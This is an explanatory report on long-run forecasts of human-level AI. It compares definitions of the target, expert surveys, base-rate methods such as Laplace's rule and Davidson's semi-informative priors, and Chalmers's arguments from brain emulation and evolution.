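# When might human-level AI arrive? Long-run forecasts, the choice of time scale and current trends

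## What is being forecast, and over what period

Human-level AI is AI that can do essentially everything a human mind can do, at least as well as people do it. Experts' published forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, differ widely. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Ege Erdil, 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, compares two of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought that more than a century might remain.

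Whether full human-level AI, able to do every kind of task humans can, is plausible within decades or a couple of centuries depends first on what counts as arrival. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement about timing to differing definitions. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

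### Rival definitions of the target

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, uses one of the most demanding definitions. In it, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. HLMI therefore covers wiring a house as well as writing software. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a much easier standard, a system that matches an ordinary worker in most professions.

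The AI Impacts survey also asked about full automation of labour, the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is defined by tasks instead of occupations. Respondents dated full automation of labour about 70 years later than HLMI. In principle the two should come at nearly the same time, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but they misread the question, which included the same instruction to think about feasibility as the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents may have made the same mistake.

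Other forecasters set physical work aside. Erdil, for example, forecasts when remote work will be fully automated. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages in the United States. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and another forecaster, Tamay Besiroglu, by full automation Erdil meant that a machine could do literally everything that people can do remotely, while Besiroglu said his answer depended on whether it had to do everything or most things.

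Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Erdil and two other forecasters estimated when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away, meaning each thought there was a 50% chance that AI could do this by then.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most popular term, but also the least settled. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the precise definition used for forecasts by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and skilled forecasters. The system must be commercially available, which excludes any that a laboratory keeps for internal use. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, measured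 against performance in 2025. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Compared with HLMI, this definition requires the system to beat a more skilled human, but allows a higher price and covers a narrower range of tasks.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by comparison with people. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to include systems that lack many human abilities, so AI that only sped up science could qualify if its effect were large enough. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had taken a similar approach. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that Simon expected machines that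 could substitute for any human function in an organisation, and that in 1965 he discussed them in purely economic terms.

Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition that can be met in several ways. One is for a system to be able to do the tasks involved in most full-time jobs, or those that account for more than half of the world's wages, at roughly human cost. A system that could do only remote work would probably fall short of the wage threshold, since remote work accounts for 46% of American wages and Erdil expects the share elsewhere to be lower.

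Suppose an AI does 95 of every 100 tasks in a tax accountant's work better than nine in ten accountants, but cannot do the other five, which depend on knowing a client for years. Anyone can rent it for three times the cost of an accountant. For this occupation it passes the panel's AGI test, and its price is well within the test's limit. It fails the tests for HLMI and full automation of labour because five tasks remain and the human is cheaper. Erdil would say it does not qualify, while someone content with "most things" would say it does. Whether it is transformative depends on what happens to the world after millions of copies have been at work for a while. If the price fell enough and the AI learned the last five tasks, accountancy would be within its reach on every definition. But without hands it still could not wire a house, so HLMI would not have arrived.

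A forecaster also has to say which event is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may be shorter for AI.

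### How forecasters state a date

A complete forecast is a curve that gives, for each future date, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Few people have such a curve in mind, so researchers ask for a few points on it. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Then they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If *F*(*t*) is the probability of arrival within *t* years, the median is the *t* at which *F*(*t*) = 0.5, and the 80% interval runs from the *t* at which *F*(*t*) = 0.1 to the *t* at which *F*(*t*) = 0.9.

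A single number hides most of the uncertainty in a forecast. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of early dates who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo is forecasting AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord worries that anyone who hears this forecast summarised as "4 years" will take it to mean something like three to five.

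Forecasts also depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. The HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so respondents' dates leave out the possibility of, for example, a war that destroys the world's laboratories. The question on full automation of labour did not include that assumption. A forecaster can also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This excludes delays from laws, pauses and public resistance, so it gives an earlier date than a forecast of what will actually happen.

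The expert panel's forecast shows how much a condition can matter. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute puts 2050 in its headline finding. But half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40%, and the date at which it passes 50% falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, since it multiplies medians that may come from different people.)

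### Near, far and very far

In this report, the near future is the next 10 years, the far future is the period from 10 to 200 years from now, and the very far future is everything after that. Counted from the end of 2026, the far future runs from about 2036 to 2226.

Whether human-level AI arrives in the next 10 years depends heavily on whether present trends hold and on the exact definition. The accountant's last five tasks could decide the answer. Such details matter much less over 200 years. Erdil's median in 2025 was about 20 years away and Kokotajlo's is 2030, for somewhat different targets, but that gap is small compared with two centuries. Even the survey's date for full automation of labour, 2116, falls well before 2226. After 2226, the question is mostly whether civilisation lasts and what it chooses to build, and evidence about AI has little bearing on either.

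Some forecasts extend over centuries. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* puts the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75%, if no major disaster, such as a global nuclear war, intervenes. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once said that AI might turn evil hundreds or thousands of years from now, too far off for him to work on productively. Karnofsky, who quotes the remark, thought Ng could be right about certain forms of advanced AI but had found no systematic argument for the view.

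### How "short" and "long" have moved

Much of the debate refers to short and long timelines rather than dates, and the meaning of those terms has changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the change in an April 2025 essay, *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, she recalled, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and people with long timelines replied that nothing pointed to it in the next 30. By her count, Karnofsky used 8,500 words in 2016 to justify claiming even a 10% chance by 2036. In Ord's summary of her argument, the short camp now says five years or less, and many staunch members of the long camp say 10 or 20.

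Erdil, for example, shortened his forecast from 40 years in 2023 to about 20 by 2025. That made him a relative pessimist within his field, but he observed that most people in the world would consider the same number quite aggressive. A reader who commented on Toner's essay made the point more strongly, writing that long timelines had become short among the people she knew in tech circles. The reader added that, two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether an AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and replied "not in our lifetimes". This is only one anecdote, and the physicists may not have followed AI closely. Still, whether "even the sceptics" now expect human-level AI within 20 years depends on which sceptics are counted.

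### Whether AGI already exists

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already constitute AGI. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across many domains and competence within them, but not perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of thinking, since no person is perfect or universal. They say it doesn't require a body either, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They weigh the evidence in three tiers, roughly as one would for a person: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problem solving, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that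 the best models had reached the first two tiers, and few humans ever reach the third.

The *Nature* argument compares AI with an individual human, while HLMI compares it with all human workers at once, which is a far harder standard. Nobody concludes that a tax accountant lacks general intelligence because she cannot perform surgery. So one can accept the whole *Nature* argument and still think HLMI is decades away. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* argument, makes the related complaint that the argument slips from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI.

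AI systems score lower on a more demanding test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues describe. It splits intelligence into ten domains, based on human psychometrics, and compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory.

The term "AGI" also matters commercially. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI. Since October 2025, an expert panel has had to verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached it.

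Ord would set the bar a little higher than the *Nature* comment does, but he accepts that whether AI has reached it is already debatable, as he thinks one should expect. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud and discuss what it will be like inside. On the way up they notice a faint haze, and then they can see less and less far ahead until the view begins to open again. They can never say that they have just entered the cloud, though at some point they are certainly in it, and eventually they all agree that they are above it. The cloud represents AGI and human-level intelligence, and the clear air above it represents superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. The idea of the cloud was useful in the valley, when the hikers were deciding whether to bring ropes, but it is much less useful at the cloud's edge. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about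 AI could therefore name arrival dates several years apart, which matters much more for a forecast about 2028 than for one about the next two centuries.

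## How the probability grows with the length of the period

Suppose someone believes that human-level AI has a 0.5% chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived earlier. This person would put the probability of its arrival at about 5% over the next 10 years and about 99% over the next 1,000. The same belief can therefore sound sceptical or enthusiastic, depending on the period considered.

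### A constant chance each year

The 0.5% in this example is a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is *h*, the chance that one year passes without arrival is 1 − *h*. The chance that two years pass is (1 − *h*)², and the chance that *T* years pass is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of arrival within *T* years is whatever remains:

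1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With *h* = 0.005, the probability is about 5% over 10 years, 22% over 50, 39% over 100, 78% over 300 and 99% over 1,000. For the first decade or two, it grows almost in proportion to the time. Later it grows more slowly, because AI can first arrive in 2400, for example, only if it has not arrived before then.

Anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI arriving in the next 200 years below 10% must believe that the hazard rate will average less than about 1 in 1,900 a year. That is a stronger claim than doubting that human-level AI is close. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance for the next 10 years is assuming a hazard rate of nearly 7% a year, which makes arrival within two centuries almost certain. Compared with someone who assumes 0.5% a year, this forecaster gives a probability ten times as high for the next decade but less than twice as high for the next two centuries.

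Nobody knows the hazard rate, and that matters more as the period gets longer. Suppose rates of 1% and 0.01% a year seem equally likely. The average chance of arrival within 10 years is still about 5%. Within 1,000 years it is only 55%, because arrival is nearly certain at the higher rate but has only a 10% chance at the lower one. Each year without arrival is also evidence for the lower rate, so the estimated hazard should fall as the years go by.

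### An unknown chance: Laplace and Gott

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the probability of an event when every possible chance of success, from 0 to 1, seems equally likely at the outset. If someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past *n* days, his rule of succession gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. If something has failed to happen on all *n* past occasions, the probability that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Both formulas give the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

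AI research began as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing human-level AI. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for 2027. If 2027 passes without success, the chance for 2028 drops to 1/73, and so on. To find the chance of *m* more failures in a row, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

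Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance of no arrival within *m* years. The chance of arrival in that time is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With *n* = 70, that is 12% in 10 years, 58% in 100 and 93% in 1,000.

The probability that Laplace's rule gives depends on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with an invented region that has had no earthquake for a decade. The chance that the next decade is also quiet is 2/3 if the past decade counts as one trial, but 11/21, or 52%, if it counts as ten yearly trials. They recommend a version that does not depend on this choice, in which the chance of an event in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, is *t*/(*t* + *T*). For AI the choice makes almost no difference, because after 70 years without an event this formula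 gives 12.5% for the next decade and yearly trials give 12.3%.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same formula differently. He assumed that an observer has no reason to think the present is a special moment in the life of the thing he is observing, so the present is equally likely to fall at any point between the thing's beginning and end. If something has lasted *n* years, there is a 50% chance that it is in its second half and will end within another *n* years. For the wait for human-level AI, this gives a median of 70 more years and a 95% interval from less than 2 years to about 2,700. A commenter on the online post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* noticed how close Gott's equation is to Laplace's.

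Gott's argument gives a very different date if one counts people instead of years, and it provides no basis for choosing between them. A reader commenting on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that many more people wonder about the timing of AI now than at the start, so a randomly chosen one probably lives near the end of the wait. If their number grows exponentially, the median arrival date is one doubling away. With a doubling every seven years, the median wait would be seven years instead of seventy.

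### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A worse defect of Laplace's rule is that it makes early success seem too likely. In 1956, it would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* attributes this to the starting assumption that all probabilities are equally likely. Under that assumption, the true probability is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many real processes rarely succeed.

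Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but replaced its starting assumption. Laplace's rule had given Davidson a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, which he thought too high. His shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares the rule to guessing that a building will stand for one more month because it has stood for one month so far. Anyone who knows about buildings expects it to stand longer, just as anyone who knows about ambitious research projects expects them to take more than a year.

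Davidson uses "AGI" to mean one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition leaves out physical work, so full human-level AI could come later. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learns once a year how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they are using, and that AGI still doesn't exist. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain date.

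The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. Davidson writes it as 1/*N*. After *n* failures, his estimate of the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v*, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failure wears down the original estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. With *v* = 1 it falls to 1/150, which Davidson finds reasonable. With *v* = 0.1 it collapses to 1/600, and with *v* = 10 it barely moves, to 1/105. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. The chance of success within the next *m* trials is then *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2.

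To choose *N*, Davidson looked at four reference classes, which are sets of past cases used as a guide. He gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. Because these examples exclude failures, he chose a more cautious estimate of a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

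Technologies that transformed work and society suggest an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI. Davidson counts only two such changes, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. Two in 10,000 years would imply a tiny yearly chance, but he assumes that such changes are more likely in years with more technological progress, which raises the limit to about 1/130. He gets a similar limit, 1/100, from the other exciting technologies that scientists are now trying to build. If he gave each of these a high chance, he would predict far more breakthroughs than there have been in recent decades. For the fourth class, notable mathematical conjectures, AI Impacts had found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. These are the best data of the four, but Davidson gives them the least weight because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

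He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 as his central estimate. At the end of 2020, after 64 years of failure, 1/300 gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and the ends of the range gave 1.5% and 9%. The table below moves the starting point to the end of 2026 and compares this estimate with the two simpler ones.

| Period considered | Constant 0.5% a year | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
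|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| 50 years | 22% | 41% | 12% |
| 100 years | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| 200 years | 63% | 74% | 35% |
| 300 years | 78% | 81% | 45% |
| 1,000 years | 99% | 93% | 73% |

The highest probability for the next decade is more than four times the lowest, but for the next two centuries the highest is only about twice the lowest, which is itself more than a third. None of these calculations uses any information about what AI systems can do.

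The comparison also shows that we can learn little from the failure to build AGI so far. Davidson explains this with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees ten dry days. If she had expected rain on half of all days, she should cut her estimate from 1/2 to 1/12. If she had expected rain on one day in 50, she should cut it only to 1/60, because she would have expected ten dry days anyway. Similarly, 70 years without AGI lower an initial estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370. The failure of researchers to build AGI since 1956 therefore can't by itself justify giving it a 1% chance by 2036. Anyone who gives that estimate must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries, or must be relying on evidence about AI itself.

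### Counting effort instead of years

AI research is presumably more likely to succeed in a year when thousands of people work on it than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation, this time defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. He assumed that a research field normally grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on the number of published papers.

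At 11% growth, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as about 159 years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 more years of trials. The probability of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. This is twice the estimate based on calendar years, because the extra future trials raise the probability by more than the extra past failures lower it.

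Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute, or calculation, anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He expected the price of compute to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and considered top spending on one system of anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion. To convert between research and compute, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. After also considering estimates based on the brain and evolution, some of which start the count much later than 1956, he arrived at a central figure of 15% for 2036.

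| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, AGI by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, AGI by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute, AGI by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined, AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Combined, AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

For the combined central estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each method of counting and the other 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of any method that had made AGI likely before 2020. If two methods started with equal weight, and one had given a 50% chance of no AGI by then while the other had given 25%, the first should end up with twice the weight of the second.

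Taking the growth of inputs into account doubled the central estimate for 2036, from 4% to 8%, but raised the estimate for 2100 only from 18% to 20%. This is partly because the probability assigned to human-level AI being impossible lowers both estimates, but mainly because Davidson assumed fast growth would not last. After 2036, he let the number of researchers grow at the ordinary rate of 4.3% and held spending on compute constant. The few years of fast growth therefore contain many trials, and the later years contain fewer.

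For example, suppose a field has used 100,000 researcher-years in total and employs 11,000 researchers. This year they add 11% to the total, or roughly 11 trials. If the workforce stays at 11,000, the total reaches 210,000 after ten years, and a year's work then adds only 5%. After a century, it adds less than 1%.

Davidson counts percentage increases because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success, exponential growth would concentrate most of the probability in about 20 years, which he considers far too confident. Counting percentage increases also fits the finding in economics that new ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances.

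The choice between counting calendar years and researcher-years has a large effect on forecasts for the very far future. When Davidson counted calendar years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, he found only a 3% chance that AGI would take more than 10,000 years of effort. He then counted researcher-years, assuming that the number of researchers would grow at 12.9% a year until 2100 and stay constant afterwards. The chance that AGI would take more than 10,000 years rose to 32%, and the chance that it would take more than 1.2 million years was still 28%. In that model, most of the probability of success falls before 2100, and the next million years add little. The common intuition that anything possible will happen eventually therefore assumes that effort keeps growing or that each year brings a new chance of success.

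### Why the probability may never reach 100%

Even with a constant hazard rate, arrival is certain in the long run only if nothing can permanently stop AI research. A disaster might destroy the civilisation that does the research, or governments might ban it and keep the ban in force for good. Let *c* be the yearly chance of such an ending. Each year, AI arrives with probability *h*, the effort ends with probability *c*, or nothing happens and the process goes on to the next year. Sooner or later one of the two events happens, and the chance that it is the arrival of AI is roughly

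*h*/(*h* + *c*)

If *h* is 0.5% and *c* is 0.1%, the probability that AI eventually arrives is 83%. If *h* and *c* are equal, it is 50%. The competing risk makes hardly any difference over short periods. With the first pair of values, it leaves the chance of arrival within 10 years at about 5% and lowers the chance within 100 years only from 39% to 38%. Over 1,000 years, it lowers the chance from 99% to 83%.

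The ceiling is lower if the hazard rate falls over time, as it does for Laplace and Davidson. Davidson's first-trial probability is 1/300, which 70 years of failure have lowered to 1/370, or about 0.27% a year. If that rate stayed constant and the annual risk of disaster, *c*, were 0.1%, the eventual chance of arrival would be 73%. But the rate falls with each further year of failure while *c* stays the same, so the eventual chance is only about 60%.

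A pause matters much less than a permanent ban. A 50-year moratorium would take up most of the next 60 years but only 5% of the next 1,000. The possibility that AGI cannot be built at all sets a different kind of ceiling on the probability. Someone who initially gives this possibility a 20% chance can never put the probability of AGI above 80%, and the failures to build it so far should make that person slightly more pessimistic. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson found that the 20% had grown to 23% by 2020.

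### Objections and replies

One objection is that 1956 is an arbitrary starting point. People have dreamed of automating their work for thousands of years, while computers with anything like the power of the brain have been affordable only since about 2000. This is a serious problem for Laplace's rule, under which Davidson found that the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the count starts in 1800 and 43% if it starts in 2000. The starting point matters much less with a first-trial probability of 1/300: starting in 1650 gives 2.3% and starting in 2000 gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC gives 0.2% if every year counts equally, but about 3% when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress.

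The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Davidson's reviewers suggested other candidates, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold, and some of these would surely have given lower numbers. He concedes that all four of his arguments are fairly weak and that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. When the first-trial probability is low, the final answer changes almost in proportion to it. He replies that the alternative is worse, because someone who uses Laplace's rule instead of choosing a reference class has still chosen a first-trial probability of 50%. His method also doesn't give alchemists the same chance as AI researchers, because no serious scientific field is looking for the philosopher's stone, people have searched for it for much longer, and there is more reason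 to think that it is impossible.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected to treating AGI research as repeated trials, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and that AGI could not have appeared by luck in 1957, since researchers had to build it up in stages. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models make success much less likely in the early years, but after about 50 years the yearly chance they give is within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The gap narrows because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are left, and there might be only one.

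That reply works only for someone who doesn't know. Davidson also considered a case in which three independent problems are known to remain, each of which researchers have been trying to solve since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous assumption about each problem, the chance of solving all three is only 0.8% by 2036, rising to 22% by 2120. The chance would be much higher if the problems weren't independent and a single advance could solve all three.

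The most serious objection is that the method ignores what people know about AI. Davidson did this on purpose, to get a starting point that other evidence could raise or lower. He thought this made his near-term figures too high, since AI in 2021 was visibly more than a year or two from AGI. Assuming no AGI by 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. By 2026, the evidence he had left out supported higher figures instead. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. How much that evidence should change the starting point is a separate question, and it matters far more for the next 10 years than for the next 200.

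## Arguments that human-level AI is possible within centuries

Davidson initially gave 10% weight to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. Whether anyone can is partly a philosophical question. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to answer it without extrapolating from computer hardware, which he thought was a poor guide. He set out his argument in numbered premises, so readers who reject the conclusion can see what they would have to deny.

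### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers was arguing for superintelligence. He says there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. And if there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Full human-level AI probably requires something close to AI+, since a machine that only matched an average person would fall well short of HLMI.

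Chalmers expects AI "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later stage "soon after", meaning within decades. In a blog post titled *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasted these time scales with the scenarios that seemed to have inspired the argument, such as a harmless-looking machine in a basement that grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. Chalmers chose the long periods deliberately. The statistician I. J. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040 but put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half, though neither figure follows from his premises. He thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close.

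Every step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters (such as nuclear war), lack of motivation and active prevention. He doesn't define a defeater as anything that prevents AI, because "it will happen unless something prevents it" is true of everything. His conclusion is still conditional, so a forecast must also include the chance of a defeater, which is the competing risk that limits long-run probabilities.

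The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so an AI made that way should soon have a better successor. Biological reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He admits that this could fail. If a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would level off at about 21%. That would weaken the case for superintelligence but hardly affect the case for human-level AI, which rests on two arguments for the opening premise.

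### Copying the brain

The emulation argument is the simpler of the two. The brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey laws. Before long, people will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation that behaves like a person is AI. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers's argument that people will be able to emulate a brain "before long" is weakest on timing. He argues that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and can therefore simulate anything made of them. If that is right, it shows that emulating a brain is possible, but it would still be right if the job took 10,000 years. He bases the timing on a loose trend, which is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight.

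*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the task of emulating a brain on a computer into scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan the brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice. To interpret the images, software would line them up, trace every neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimate how each cell and connection behaves. A computer would then simulate the whole network, along with a body and surroundings for it to interact with.

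Engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how intelligence works, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read. They would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. They would also need what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the fine workings affect behaviour only through a few summary quantities. Computers have such a level, so an emulator of an old games console can copy its bits and ignore its electric currents. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains are like them in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected the right level to lie between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. They thought this would require images with a resolution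 of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

Scanning has improved greatly since then. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), by September 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit fly brains. They had also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish finely enough to see synapses, and were proofreading the software's tracings of neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the first wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* to about $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost nearly $9 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are large and intricate and people have to do much of the proofreading.

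A wiring diagram also leaves out most of what determines how a circuit behaves. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that make a synapse strong or weak. Researchers can fill some of the gap by recording living brains, and they can now follow about a million cortical neurons in mice. But no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of larger brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. Researchers will therefore have to infer what neurons do from how they look, which is an unsolved problem. Models of *C. elegans* reproduce some of its behaviours, but nobody has yet demonstrated a validated emulation of the worm, which comes before insects, mice and humans on the 2008 roadmap.

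None of this is strong evidence that emulation is impossible, partly because so few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated how scanning, computing, neuroscience and funding might develop. Assuming emulation is feasible, he found a significant chance of success before 2064, though his model predates more than a decade of progress.

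The emulation argument is good evidence that human-level AI is possible, but it only helps predict when emulation could produce it. If a company gets there first by training neural networks, the date won't depend on progress in scanning zebrafish brains. A single emulation also wouldn't be enough for HLMI, because a perfect copy of an accountant could do only what that accountant can do. Engineers would need improved copies of people from every trade, some of them with robot bodies.

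### Evolution as a precedent

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier drawn a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

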